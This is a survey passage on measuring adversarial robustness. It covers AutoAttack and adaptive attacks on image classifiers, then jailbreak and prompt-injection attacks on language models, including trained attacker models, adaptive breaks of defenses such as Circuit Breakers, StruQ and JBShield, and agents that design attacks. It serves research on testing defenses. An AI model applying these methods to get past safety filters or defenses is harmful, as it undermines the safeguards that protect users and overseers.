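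Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of PGD on 43 models. With the cross-entropy loss, Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 32 models. Most of the exceptions had masked gradients, and on those, PGD did best with a constant step size of 2ε. Average accuracy was only slightly lower under Auto-PGD (54.00%) than under the most successful of the six versions (54.84%), so the main benefit of Auto-PGD is that the evaluator doesn't have to tune the step size. Changing the loss made a bigger difference, lowering average accuracy under Auto-PGD to 48.53%.

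### A loss that ignores the scale of the logits

The cross-entropy loss is −log p_y, where p_y is the probability that the model gives the correct class y. Let zᵢ be the logit of class i and pᵢ its probability. The gradient with respect to the image is then

−(1 − p_y) ∇z_y + sum over i ≠ y of pᵢ ∇zᵢ

If the model is almost certain of the correct class, 1 − p_y and the probabilities of the other classes are all close to zero. The computer may round the whole gradient to zero, leaving PGD with no direction to step in.

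A model can reach this state without becoming more robust. Suppose a model gives an image logits of 5, 3 and 1, and the first class is correct. That class has probability 0.87, so the gradient is usable. Multiplying all the model's logits by 100 changes none of its predictions, but the probability rounds to 1 and the gradient disappears.

The difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss avoids this problem:

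DLR(x, y) = −(z_y − max over i ≠ y of zᵢ) / (z_π1 − z_π3)

Here z_π1 and z_π3 are the largest and third-largest logits. In the example, the loss is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5. Multiplying the logits by 100 gives −(500 − 300)/(500 − 100), which is still −0.5. Adding a constant to every logit doesn't change the loss either. The loss is negative while the prediction is correct and becomes positive when another class has the largest logit.

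An older alternative uses only the numerator, which changes from −2 to −200 in the example. Its gradient does not vanish when the model is confident, but it still depends on the scale of the logits. On individual models, attacks using this loss left accuracy up to 21 points higher than attacks using the DLR loss, and at most 5 points lower.

The scale of a network's logits can greatly affect its measured robustness. A CIFAR-10 network by Atzmon and colleagues had 81.30% clean accuracy. Its accuracy was 79.67% under Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss, but only 41.16% with the DLR loss. Nearly all its cross-entropy gradients were zero. When Croce and Hein divided its logits by a constant, ordinary PGD also began to work.

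AutoAttack uses a targeted version of the DLR loss, which aims at one wrong class t at a time:

−(z_y − z_t) / (z_π1 − (z_π3 + z_π4)/2)

On CIFAR-10, nine targets cover every wrong class. Attacking each target in turn gave lower accuracy than the untargeted version with five restarts on 35 of 36 CIFAR and ImageNet networks. The formula uses the fourth-largest logit, so it needs at least four classes. The DLR loss also fixes only one cause of masking. If the logits themselves stay flat around an image, it has no useful gradient either.

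### The boundary attack and the combined score

*Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) introduced FAB, which searches for the nearest error instead of the highest loss. At each step, FAB treats the boundary between the correct class and a target class as if it were flat, because the nearest point on a flat boundary is easy to calculate. When the attacker may change every pixel value, the estimated distance is

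(z_y − z_t) / (sum of the absolute slopes of z_y − z_t)

If the correct class leads by 2 in logits and the absolute slopes add up to 80, the boundary is about 0.025 away, or 6.4/255. Real boundaries curve, so FAB repeats the calculation from new points and keeps the smallest change that causes an error. The attack succeeds if that change is within ε. FAB uses the slopes of the logits directly, so extreme confidence does not stop it the way it stops cross-entropy PGD.

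AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. This matters when one attack fails to find any errors, as FAB did on a network by Xiao and colleagues, and when attacks with similar success rates break different images. On the same network, accuracy was 20.44% under Square Attack alone and 18.50% under the ensemble, so the gradient attacks broke about 2% of all images after Square Attack had failed on them.

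| CIFAR-10 network | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | FAB | Square Attack | AutoAttack | Originally reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training (Mądry and colleagues) | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% | 47.04% |
| FGSM training with a random start | 45.90% | 43.22% | 43.74% | 53.32% | 43.21% | 46.06% |
| Feature scattering | 64.42% | 37.29% | 38.48% | 59.12% | 36.64% | 60.6% |
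| Atzmon and colleagues | 79.67% | 41.16% | 40.73% | 47.99% | 40.22% | 43.17% |
| Xiao and colleagues | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% | 52.4% |

The individual attack scores help with diagnosis. On the first two networks, the three gradient attacks nearly agree and Square Attack is weaker, as expected on a sound model. On the other three networks, the gaps between attacks are large, and on the last one Square Attack beats every gradient attack, which is a clear sign of masking. Targeted DLR was the most dependable attack. It was never more than 12 points behind the best of the four, while each of the others was at least 58 points behind on some model.

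### The 2020 re-evaluation of published defenses

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 models from recently published defenses. Robust accuracy was lower than reported for all but one model, by more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 points for eight. For the exception, the reported accuracy was 0.03 points below AutoAttack's result, but its developers had used a PGD attack with 200 steps and 180 restarts. Some of the overestimates came from researchers who had tried to follow published guidelines for testing defenses.

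The feature-scattering network was among those with large reductions. It had kept at least 79.5% accuracy under the transferred attacks of Naseer and colleagues, more than twice its accuracy under AutoAttack. The reduction was only 2.85 points for the FGSM-trained network of Wong and colleagues, about the same as for the PGD-trained network. Its single-step training had produced real robustness, while several more elaborate defenses had almost none.

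### Fast training methods in 2026

The benchmark by Pan and Yao gives a more recent picture, because it reports both PGD and AutoAttack accuracy for 21 training methods. These are some of the CIFAR-10 results, averaged over three seeds:

| Training method | PGD-10 | PGD-50 | AutoAttack | Drop from PGD-10 to AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 48.35% | 46.31% | 44.33% | 4.0 points |
| PGD with weight averaging | 55.05% | 54.17% | 50.49% | 4.6 points |
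| LIET | 56.69% | 55.97% | 49.99% | 6.7 points |
| FGSM with random start | 49.15% | 48.27% | 43.09% | 6.1 points |
| SSAT | 52.40% | 51.46% | 38.33% | 14.1 points |
| ELLE | 50.74% | 47.19% | 32.46% | 18.3 points |

Some drop is normal, since AutoAttack is stronger than PGD-10. For 19 of the 21 methods, the drop was between 4.0 and 7.1 points. Even normal drops can change a ranking. LIET led PGD training with weight averaging by 1.8 points under PGD-50 but fell half a point behind under AutoAttack.

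SSAT, a single-step method, has a much larger drop. It appears 4 points more robust than PGD training under PGD-10 but is 6 points less robust under AutoAttack. Adding PGD steps would not have revealed this, because going from 10 steps to 50 lowered SSAT's accuracy by less than a point. AutoAttack accuracy varied little between seeds (a standard deviation of 1.55 points), so the problem doesn't seem to be an occasional collapse. On CIFAR-100, SSAT's drop was an ordinary 6.1 points, so the effect depends on the dataset. Scores for the four component attacks would help explain the effect, but the benchmark reports only the combined result.

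Plain FGSM training scored 37.28% under AutoAttack in this benchmark, although its robust accuracy usually collapses to zero. This is probably because selecting checkpoints by PGD-10 accuracy usually excluded collapsed weights.

### Working out what happened to ELLE

ELLE's average hides a large difference between its three runs. Suppose two of the models have the same accuracy a, and the third has a lower accuracy b. If m is the mean and s the sample standard deviation, then

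a = m + s/√3 and b = m − 2s/√3

| Attack | Mean and standard deviation | Two equal models | Third model |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-10 | 50.74 ± 3.46 | 52.7% | 46.7% |
| PGD-50 | 47.19 ± 8.82 | 52.3% | 37.0% |
| AutoAttack | 32.46 ± 25.27 | 47.0% | 3.3% |

On these assumptions, two models are sound, with a drop of 5.7 points from PGD-10 to AutoAttack. The third looks only slightly worse than the others under PGD-10 but has almost no robustness. Its 37.0% under PGD-50 is a partial warning, but an evaluator who saw only that figure might conclude that the model was fairly robust.

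These per-model figures are inferred, because the benchmark paper gives only means and standard deviations. Results for each seed would confirm or correct them. It is reasonable to assume that two of the models have equal accuracy, since most of the stable methods varied by well under a percentage point between seeds. The standard deviations are probably sample deviations, because treating them as population deviations would give the third model an accuracy of −3.3% under AutoAttack.

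A large spread between seeds does not by itself show that robustness is illusory. FGSM with a random start had about the same standard deviation under PGD-10 (5.09 points) as under AutoAttack (5.33). At least one of its models was probably weaker than the others, and PGD-10 was enough to detect the weakness. ELLE's spread, by contrast, grew as the attacks became stronger, which suggests that the weaker attacks were missing errors on one model.

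CR Attack, another strong attack in the benchmark, gave accuracies within 0.2 points of AutoAttack's on every CIFAR-10 method except ELLE. ELLE's average accuracy was 39.77% under CR Attack and 32.46% under AutoAttack. The same calculation puts the third model at about 25% under CR Attack, so CR Attack missed many of the errors that AutoAttack found.

### Limits of a fixed ensemble

Croce and Hein recommended AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defenses, not as the strongest possible attack. Its result does not show how far the measured accuracy is from the model's true robustness. Later researchers have looked for better combinations of attacks.

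Liu, Peng and Tang (2022), in *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, built ensembles with a program called AutoAE. It starts with no attacks and repeatedly adds whichever attack and number of steps break the most additional images per step. Suppose it first adds attack A, which breaks 50 of 100 images in 50 steps. Attack B breaks 48 images in 50 steps, but A missed only two of them. Attack C breaks 20 images in 40 steps, and A missed 15 of those, so the program adds C next.

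This simple rule guarantees that, on the model and images used to build the ensemble, the ensemble's success rate is at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best that any ensemble from the same pool could achieve in the same number of steps. The guarantee does not extend to other models, so Liu and colleagues built one ensemble for per-pixel limits and one for Euclidean limits, each on a single CIFAR-10 model, and ran them unchanged on 45 leading defenses. In 29 cases the result was lower than the best known evaluation.

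The improvements were often small. On the ten highest-ranked CIFAR-10 defenses under the per-pixel limit, AutoAE reduced accuracy to at most 0.09 percentage points below the best previous result, a difference of nine images out of 10,000. For established adversarial training methods, AutoAttack's accuracy estimates were already close to those from stronger ensembles.

In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) reached a similar result by comparing whole curves of accuracy against the size of the change. They ran a large pool of attacks and kept the smallest successful change for each image. They then scored each ensemble by how closely its curve approached the pool's, with 100% meaning a match at every size. On 13 models not used to choose the ensembles, AutoAttack scored between 98.3% and 99.7% under a per-pixel limit. Their own ensemble, with up to 12,000 model evaluations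 per image, scored between 99.1% and 99.9% and matched or beat AutoAttack on ten models. Under a Euclidean limit, their ensemble's advantage was greater, and AutoAttack's lowest score was 93.7%.

This comparison somewhat favors the new ensembles, because they come from the same pool of attacks that defines a perfect score. AutoAttack also tests only one limit at a time, so Scionis and colleagues had to estimate its curve by drawing straight lines between its results at ten limits. Their criticism of testing at a single limit is still valid, because changing the limit moved 17 of 20 defenses by at least five places in the ranking on CIFAR-10 with Euclidean changes.

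AutoAttack can also use more computation than is needed to evaluate a model. Melis, Scionis and colleagues, in *Less is more*, found that simpler sequences of attacks often matched the full ensemble on four robust models. *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* reports lower accuracy than existing methods on nearly 50 defenses, with about a tenth of the iterations. Its attack learns which starting points work on a model and stops early on images that are hard to attack. Using less computation is reasonable for routine comparisons, but a component that adds nothing on four robust models may be the only one that works on one with masked gradients. In the table of CIFAR-10 networks, Square Attack hardly affects the results in the first two rows but accounts for most of the errors found in the last.

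Randomized classifiers need a modified version of AutoAttack. FAB stops at or very near a class boundary, so a small random variation in the model can make the attack fail. Croce and Hein's version for these models omits FAB, averages each Auto-PGD gradient over 20 runs, and evaluates each Square Attack change by its average effect over 20 runs. It reduced one randomized classifier's accuracy from a reported 51.48% to 45.56%. For a group of models in which randomness had little influence, they computed ordinary attacks on one model, without averaging, and reused the images on the others. One of the other models had 63.07% accuracy under FAB but 11.69% under cross-entropy Auto-PGD, which supports omitting FAB. The AutoAttack software has included automatic warnings about unsuitable models since 2021, but some defenses need an attack tailored to the way they work.

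### Exact verification

Only a proof can give a guarantee that no allowed change causes an error. The mixed-integer linear programs that Wong and colleagues used on small MNIST networks work by describing the whole network as a set of linear constraints. The difficult part is the rectified linear unit, which turns its input v into the output r = max(0, v). If v always lies between a negative number l and a positive number u for the allowed images, the unit is equivalent to

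r ≥ 0, r ≥ v, r ≤ v − l(1 − b), r ≤ u·b, with b equal to 0 or 1

The constraints force r = v when b = 1 and r = 0 when b = 0. A solver either finds an allowed image that the network misclassifies or proves that there is none. Unlike PGD, the solver doesn't follow gradients, so gradient masking cannot cause it to miss such an image.

The computation grows quickly because n units that could be either on or off have up to 2ⁿ combinations, although a good solver can rule out many at once. Allowing larger pixel changes makes more units uncertain, which helps explain why Wong and colleagues could verify changes of up to 0.1 per pixel but not 0.3, even though their networks had only two convolutional layers and one layer of 100 units. They had trained the networks with a limit of 0.3, so the proof covers only part of the range that training was meant to protect. At 0.3, the FGSM-trained network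 had 88.77% accuracy under PGD, but there is no proof of how much of that was real.

Some training methods make it easier to prove how robust a network is. Croce and Hein tested AutoAttack on an MNIST network trained this way, allowing changes of up to 0.3. The network's verified accuracy was at least 93.32%, and AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 93.96%, so its true robust accuracy is known to within 0.64 points. Accuracy was 93.97% under Square Attack alone, 95.32% under cross-entropy Auto-PGD and 96.84% under FAB. This result on one network does not show that AutoAttack is equally accurate on larger ones, where no comparable proof is available.

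### What a standard test for language models would need

Limbach, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) argue in *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* that language models still have no equivalent of AutoAttack. In their view, a standard attack should work without access to the model's weights, adapt to each target and need little computation or manual work. It should also carry over to new requests and models, and produce replies that are actually harmful.

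Developers have shared test suites. HarmBench (2024) provides harmful requests, a framework for running automated attacks and a classifier for judging replies. JailbreakBench provides 100 harmful requests and an evaluation pipeline. AdversariaLLM (2025) is a modular toolbox for robustness research. These tools make experiments easier to repeat, but two developers can use the same requests and still choose different attacks, budgets and judges. *Activation Surgery* (2026) notes that studies also define a successful jailbreak differently, so their success rates are not always comparable.

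A standard suite would have to fix the attack methods and not just a list of prompts. AutoAttack's settings never change, but its search produces new images for every model. A fixed list of jailbreak prompts cannot adapt to a defense, and a developer could train on it.

It would also need several attacks, because their relative strength varies greatly between models. Limbach and colleagues gave most of their attacks 512 replies per request. They tested Llama 3 8B without an added defense, with circuit breakers, and with continuous adversarial training, which uses embedding-space attacks. The table gives ASRs on 60 requests:

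| Attack | Llama 3 | With circuit breakers | With continuous adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 53% | 0% | 2% |
| Best-of-N sampling | 73% | 5% | 0% |
| PAIR (another model rewrites the prompt) | 33% | 5% | 15% |
| Jailbreak-R1 (a model trained to write attacks) | 72% | 13% | 42% |
| Inpainting (a diffusion model fills in the prompt) | 58% | 32% | 12% |
| IHO (the inpainting model, trained against the target) | 73% | 62% | 57% |

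Best-of-N sampling tied for the highest ASR on the undefended model but never succeeded on the adversarially trained one. Inpainting did better than Jailbreak-R1 against circuit breakers but much worse against adversarial training. An evaluator who relied on any one of the first five attacks alone could badly underestimate the ASR of at least one defended model.

The natural way to combine attacks is AutoAttack's rule, which counts a request as broken if any attack succeeds. The six-attack ensemble of Beyer and colleagues works this way. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) applies the same idea to different settings of one attack. It distinguishes the best setting's attack success rate (ASR), the average ASR across settings, and the union, which is the share of requests broken by at least one setting. Only the union corresponds to AutoAttack's score. If three settings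 break 40, 30 and 20 of 100 requests, the best ASR is 40% and the average is 30%, but the union could be anywhere from 40% to 90%, depending on how much the broken requests overlap.

Running more attacks does not always make up for each one being weak. Against circuit breakers, the success rates of the first five attacks in the table add up to 55%. Even if no two of them broke the same request, together they would break fewer than Indirect Harmfulness Optimization (IHO), which reached 62% alone. IHO trains a model to write attack prompts. It sends candidate prompts to the target, has a judge score the replies, and trains the attacker to prefer the prompts that scored higher. IHO needs only the target's text output, so it also works when a filter surrounds the model.

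An attacker trained on one model can work against another. GLM-5.3-Flash is a commercial model that runs behind a content filter its provider has not described. With 128 attempts per request, Jailbreak-R1 had an ASR of 22.5% and inpainting 27.5%. An IHO attacker trained directly on GLM reached 85.0%, and one trained on an open Qwen model reached 92.5%. Transfer worked less well when the two models differed greatly in robustness. Access can also be an obstacle. OpenAI suspended the team's account during early experiments, despite its research grant for this kind of testing.

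IHO may become part of a standard suite of attacks, but it cannot replace the suite. AutoAttack is reliable largely because its attacks fail for different reasons, whereas a single trained attacker has one set of blind spots. IHO also learns from a judge's scores, so it can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes.

### When the judge is wrong

Adding a fifth attack to AutoAttack can only bring its estimate of robustness closer to the true value. But in a language-model ensemble that counts any flagged reply as a success, each new attack can also add false successes, as repeated sampling does.

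The size of the error in the measured attack success rate depends on the judge and the attack. In an extreme case, two judges used by Nguyen and colleagues gave success rates of 96.0% and 2.7% for the same attacks. In *All you need to break LLMs*, a person checked replies that the automated judge had scored as clearly harmful. Limbach and colleagues concluded that judges can overstate the success rate by up to 213%, which would turn a true rate of 20% into a measured rate of about 63%. *Break Me If You Can* (2026) used a majority vote of three language models with HarmBench's judging instructions, and people confirmed 94.2% of the replies flagged as harmful.

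Limbach and colleagues used their human labels to correct the ASR. Let q be the share of flagged replies that a person confirms, and let Kᵢ be the number of flagged replies for request i. The corrected rate is

average over i of [ 1 − (1 − q)^Kᵢ ]

If people confirm half of the flagged replies, a request with one flagged reply counts as 0.5 of a success, and a request with five counts as 0.97. IHO remained well ahead of plain inpainting after this correction, although its attack success rate fell, especially against circuit breakers.

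The formula assumes that the judge's errors are independent. But a judge may wrongly flag every reply to a request, for example because the topic sounds dangerous. Five flagged replies are then hardly better evidence than one, and the corrected ASR is still too high. An evaluator can avoid this assumption by having a person read the flagged replies for each request until one proves harmful or none are left.

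Both human checks covered only replies that the judge had flagged, so they can reveal false successes but not harmful replies that the judge missed. To find those, people also need to read a random sample of the replies it did not flag.

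## Testing with attacks designed for the defense

AutoAttack runs the same attacks on every classifier, so it can miss weaknesses that someone who had studied the defense would find. An adaptive attack uses knowledge of the defense. Athalye and colleagues define it as an attack designed after the defense is complete and limited only by the threat model. If the developers later change the defense, they need a new adaptive attack, just as they would need fresh test data after tuning a model on the old data.

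### Building an adaptive attack

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, describe the process step by step. The attacker reads the paper and the code, and forms a hypothesis about which part of the defense makes ordinary attacks fail. The attacker then changes whichever part of the attack that obstacle affects:

- **The loss**, if maximizing it doesn't produce the kind of error the attacker needs.
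- **The gradient estimate**, if the defense makes gradients missing, random or misleading.
- **The search**, if it stops too early or gets stuck.

If the new attack fails, the attacker looks for the reason and tries again. Tramèr and colleagues recommend keeping the attack as close as possible to plain gradient descent on the whole defense, because the failures of a simple attack are easier to diagnose.

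One defense shows why the attack's loss matters. It adds random noise to an image and flags the image as adversarial if the logits change more than usual. PGD makes the model abnormally confident in the wrong class, which the detector flags. An attack that stops just past the class boundary also fails, because noise easily moves the image back across it. The defense's developers had tried averaging PGD's gradients over the noise, but they kept a loss that rewards extreme confidence.

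Tramèr and colleagues instead picked an ordinary image from another class and altered the attacked image until its logits matched those of the ordinary image. This always fooled the classifier, and the detector flagged only 17% of the altered images, compared with the 71.4% its developers had reported. When they also averaged over the noise, the detector flagged none, though it does flag some clean images.

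### Three kinds of obfuscated gradients

Many defenses stop PGD by spoiling its gradients. Athalye and colleagues distinguish three ways this happens and give a remedy for each:

| Kind | Cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Shattered gradients | A non-differentiable operation or a numerical problem makes the gradient missing or wrong | Approximate the operation when computing the gradient |
| Stochastic gradients | The defense makes random choices, and each gradient reflects only one of them | Average the gradient over many random choices |
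| Vanishing or exploding gradients | A very long computation makes the gradient tiny or huge | Search over a different variable that avoids the long computation |

The first remedy is called backward pass differentiable approximation. Suppose a defense rounds every pixel value to the nearest tenth before classification. A value of 0.52 becomes 0.5, and so does 0.521, so the gradient is zero. Over a longer distance, though, the output does follow the input, since 0.56 becomes 0.6. The attacker therefore runs the real defense to get its prediction, but computes the gradient as if rounding had a slope of 1. If g is the rounding step and f is the classifier, then

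∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f, evaluated at g(x)

This works for any g whose output stays close to its input. For other operations, the attacker substitutes a similar smooth function. The substitution applies only to the gradient. Athalye and colleagues found that also replacing g in the prediction made the attack much weaker or useless.

Averaging over randomness is also called expectation over transformation. At every step, the attacker runs the defense several times on the same image and averages the gradients. Suppose the true average slope for one pixel value is 0.1, and the defense's random choices add normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. PGD uses only the sign of the slope. A single run gives the correct sign 58% of the time, compared with 84% for the average of 25 runs and 98% for the average of 100.

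The third remedy is for defenses that replace each image with a similar one from a restricted set, such as the images a particular generator can produce. The attacker searches only within that set. A perfect version of the defense would leave the altered image unchanged, so the attacker can ignore the replacement step.

These remedies account for the broken defenses in the 2018 study by Athalye and colleagues, in which seven of nine relied on obfuscated gradients. Some of the results were:

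| Defense | Kind of gradient problem | Accuracy reported by its developers | Accuracy under the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Shattered | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | Shattered | 80% | 30% |
| Random resizing and padding | Stochastic | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Vanishing | 46% | 9% |

The result for PixelDefend is close to the 10% that Uesato and colleagues measured without using gradients. Athalye and colleagues only partially broke the seventh defense, which kept 55% accuracy on MNIST. Both defenses that did not rely on obfuscated gradients were forms of adversarial training.

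Thermometer encoding turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. Its developers trained the network against a seven-step attack they had designed for these codes. The network resisted that attack well, but the adaptive attack cut its accuracy to 30%, far below the 47% that PGD training achieves without the encoding. Athalye and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the weak training attack. An earlier warning sign was that images transferred from another model lowered the network's accuracy to 67%, while the developers' white-box attack left it at 80%.

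### When developers had already tried adaptive attacks

By 2020, nearly all new defenses came with an adaptive evaluation. Tramèr and colleagues selected 13 of these defenses from leading conferences and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one. They used only well-known techniques, so the developers could have found the same weaknesses by evaluating their defenses more carefully. Many had reused an attack that broke an earlier defense without adjusting it to their own.

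One of the 13 defenses, k-winners-take-all, keeps the k largest values in each layer of a network and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which values are kept, so the loss consists of tiny plateaus with sudden jumps between them. The gradient on one plateau doesn't help predict the loss on the next. When Tramèr and colleagues increased PGD from 40 steps to 400, the loss fluctuated wildly and the attack seemed to find errors by chance.

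The adaptive attack then estimated the average slope around each image from 20,000 random perturbations, and repeated this for 100 steps. The accuracy of the adversarially trained version fell from a reported 50.0% to 0.16%. AutoAttack had left a network from the same developers with 18.50% accuracy, so a fixed ensemble can correctly show that a defense is weak and still considerably overestimate its robustness. The adaptive attack needed about two million evaluations per image, compared with 5,000 queries for Square Attack.

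An ordinary PGD-trained network would have had far better accuracy than 0.16%. Tramèr and colleagues found that several defenses made adversarial training worse in this way. A component that stops the evaluator's attack also stops the attack used in training, so the model is never trained on the examples it needs.

### Passing all five warning signs

Developers of randomized defenses often check for the five warning signs listed by Athalye and colleagues and, if they find none, conclude that the robustness is real. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) presents a counterexample called parametric noise injection, which adds random noise to a network's weights or internal values and learns during training how much to add. This defense showed none of the five signs in its developers' tests.

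Popovic and colleagues trained networks on 100 ImageNet classes with the fast single-step method of Wong and colleagues. They attacked each one with ordinary gradients and with gradients averaged over 25 runs. With a limit of 4/255, the results for one version of the defense were:

| Network | Clean | FGSM | PGD-10 | PGD-10, averaged gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without noise | 78.12% | 61.72% | 50.94% | not needed |
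| With noise | 82.02% | 71.24% | 60.60% | 44.50% |

The noise appears to add almost 10 points of robustness under ordinary PGD, but averaging the gradients shows that it removed more than 6. PGD did more damage than FGSM throughout, so comparing the two would not have revealed the problem. All five versions of the defense tested at this limit scored below the noise-free network when the attack averaged gradients, at 42.62% to 48.00%.

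The noise may also have weakened the single-step training attack, leaving the network with easier examples. That would fit the higher clean accuracy, since networks trained on weaker attacks tend to do better on clean images. Popovic and colleagues did not test this explanation. They also fine-tuned a transformer on all 1,000 classes, where the noise raised PGD-10 accuracy from 27.24% to 31.07%, and averaging over five runs lowered it to 25.90%. The pattern is the same, but the loss of robustness is much smaller.

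Popovic and colleagues recommend adding averaged gradients to the standard tests for randomized defenses. They warn that even this may not reveal every case of obfuscated gradients.

### Twelve language-model defenses

Most defenses for language models had gone through weaker tests. Developers typically used a fixed list of known attack prompts or ran a general attack such as GCG without adjusting it to the defense. Nasr and colleagues re-tested 12 defenses with attacks that adapt to the target's responses. Each attack repeats the same cycle of proposing prompts, scoring the results, selecting the best and using them to propose more.

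- **Gradient attacks** such as GCG proved unreliable, and Nasr and colleagues used them on only one defense.
- **Reinforcement learning** trains a language model to write attacks. In each session, the attacker gets five attempts and sees the target's reply and a score after each one. It runs 32 sessions per request, and its weights are updated toward whatever scored well.
- **Search** keeps a pool of promising prompts and asks a language model to improve them, for up to 800 queries.
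- **Human red-teaming** means that people try to break the system by hand, in this case in a competition with $20,000 in prizes.

The table gives the highlighted results for the automated attacks:

| Defense | How it works | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Prompts that emphasize the user's real request | 95% or more |
| RPO | A protective prompt found by optimization | 98% |
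| Circuit Breakers | Training that disrupts activity leading to harmful replies | 100% |
| StruQ | Training to ignore instructions in outside data | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | A later defense with the same aim as StruQ | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | A separate detector | 90% or more |
| PIGuard | A separate detector | 71% |
| MELON | A second run that checks whether outside data caused the model's actions | 95% |
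| Data Sentinel | A detector that tests whether outside data makes a model forget a secret | Over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |

MetaSecAlign's developers had reported an attack success rate of 2% using the fixed attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an assistant uses tools such as email and calendars. The search attack reached 96% in the same kind of setting. Yang and colleagues also broke a smaller model with this defense using Checkpoint-GCG, a very different method, which is further evidence that the defense is weak.

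The results against MELON give a rough measure of how much knowledge of the defense helps. The search attack reached a 76% success rate when the model proposing the attacks had no description of MELON, and 95% when it had a full one. Most of the success therefore came from persistent search, and the rest from tailoring the attack to the defense.

A defense can have an effect even when the ASR stays high. PIGuard lowered the search attack's ASR by 26 to 39 points on all four models it was paired with. But it also blocked legitimate work. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 74% to 39%. Nasr and colleagues doubt that the protection would last if the detector were adjusted to raise fewer false alarms. GPT-5 Mini was harder to attack than the other models, with an ASR of 75% with no defense and 47% with Spotlighting, but Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger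 budget would break it too.

### People against automated search

Nasr and colleagues compared human attackers with the search attack on 29 combinations of task, model and defense. The search succeeded on 69% of them within 800 queries. For each combination, at least one human participant succeeded.

This comparison favors the people, because many of them worked on each case independently, while the search had a single run. Only three participants attempted all 29 cases. The best of them succeeded on 75%, slightly more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. Participants also put more effort into some cases than others. A group of people can find weaknesses that one automated run misses, but there is little evidence that a typical skilled person does better than the search.

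The competition's success rate per submission is also a poor measure of a defense. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, 28.8% of submissions succeeded without a defense and 43.7% with Spotlighting. The rate probably rose because participants differed in skill and some sent many variations of a prompt that already worked, not because Spotlighting made the model easier to attack. Whether anyone succeeded, and after how many attempts, is more informative.

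### Two defenses re-evaluated

Circuit Breakers had been tested with strong kinds of attack from the start. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024) describes prefilling, embedding-space attacks and direct manipulation of the model's internal activity. The embedding-space attack had an ASR of 15.7% on a Mistral model and 9.6% on a Llama 3 model. Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, thought these figures suspiciously low for an attack with no limit on how far it could change the embeddings. They made three changes:

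| Attack | Mistral | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 15.7% | 9.6% |
| Different step rule and starting text | 57.2% | 51.7% |
| The same, with up to 20 replies checked per request | 100% | 100% |

The new step rule used only the sign of the gradient, as PGD does, which made the attack less sensitive to the step size. The attack also started from a different text, because the original one, a row of identical letters, made the model continue with more of the same letters. It collected a reply every five steps instead of relying on a single reply.

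None of these changes depends on how Circuit Breakers works, so the attack in the first evaluation was just poorly tuned. The improved attack also succeeded 100% of the time on three models without the defense. A model that can be broken in embedding space may still resist ordinary prompts, but Nasr and colleagues later broke Circuit Breakers with text, using a reinforcement-learning attack.

JBShield required a more specific attack. It computes two scores from the model's internal activity, one for toxic content and one for signs of a jailbreak, and flags a prompt only if both are high. Its developers reported an ASR of 0% against a version of GCG adapted to the defense. Derya and Sunar (2026), in *Revisiting JBShield*, tried several objectives on Llama 3 8B with 100 harmful requests:

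| What the attack tries to do | Requests with a suffix | Reported ASR | Successes out of 100 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppress the model's tendency to refuse | 98 | 6.1% | 6 |
| Lower the jailbreak score | 100 | 0% | 0 |
| Lower both scores equally | 98 | 14.2% | 14 |
| Lower the toxicity score | 94 | 50.0% | 47 |
| Suppress refusal and lower the toxicity score | 88 | 53.4% | 47 |

An attacker needs to bring only one score below its threshold, and lowering the toxicity score worked best. Trying to lower both scores worked much worse, because changes that reduced one tended to raise the other. Over all 100 requests, the last objective succeeded exactly as often as lowering the toxicity score alone. Derya and Sunar present it as the strongest attack, but they calculate the ASR only over requests for which the attack produced a suffix.

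JBShield also has a second stage that adjusts the model's internal activity when a score is high. With this stage included, the ASR was 30.7%. Recalibrating the detector with 10 to 50 examples of each kind of prompt still left the ASR against the detector alone between 43.6% and 64.1%.

### Attacks designed by AI agents

Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated" because each defense needs its own analysis. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested how much of that work AI agents can do. They gave agents the papers and code for 75 implementations of image defenses and asked them to write attacks. One agent broke 75% of the 24 implementations rewritten as teaching exercises, but only 13% of the 51 from real research projects. The best agent on the real code broke 21%.

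A year later, agents were improving on the best human-designed attacks for language models. In *Claudini* (2026), an agent starts with 33 published attack methods and their results. It writes a new method, runs it with a fixed amount of computation, studies the outcome and tries again. Two separate runs against a safety classifier from OpenAI produced methods with ASRs of 75% and 80% on 40 new requests, compared with 48% for the best published method.

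Agents also developed attack methods on a different problem, the task of making three unrelated models output random sequences of tokens. The best of these methods had an ASR of 100% on Meta-SecAlign-70B without any changes, compared with 82% for the best published method after extensive automatic tuning. The agents had never seen that model or its defense, so the improvement came from better optimization, not from adapting to the defense. Poor optimizers may partly explain why earlier GCG-style attacks failed on such models.

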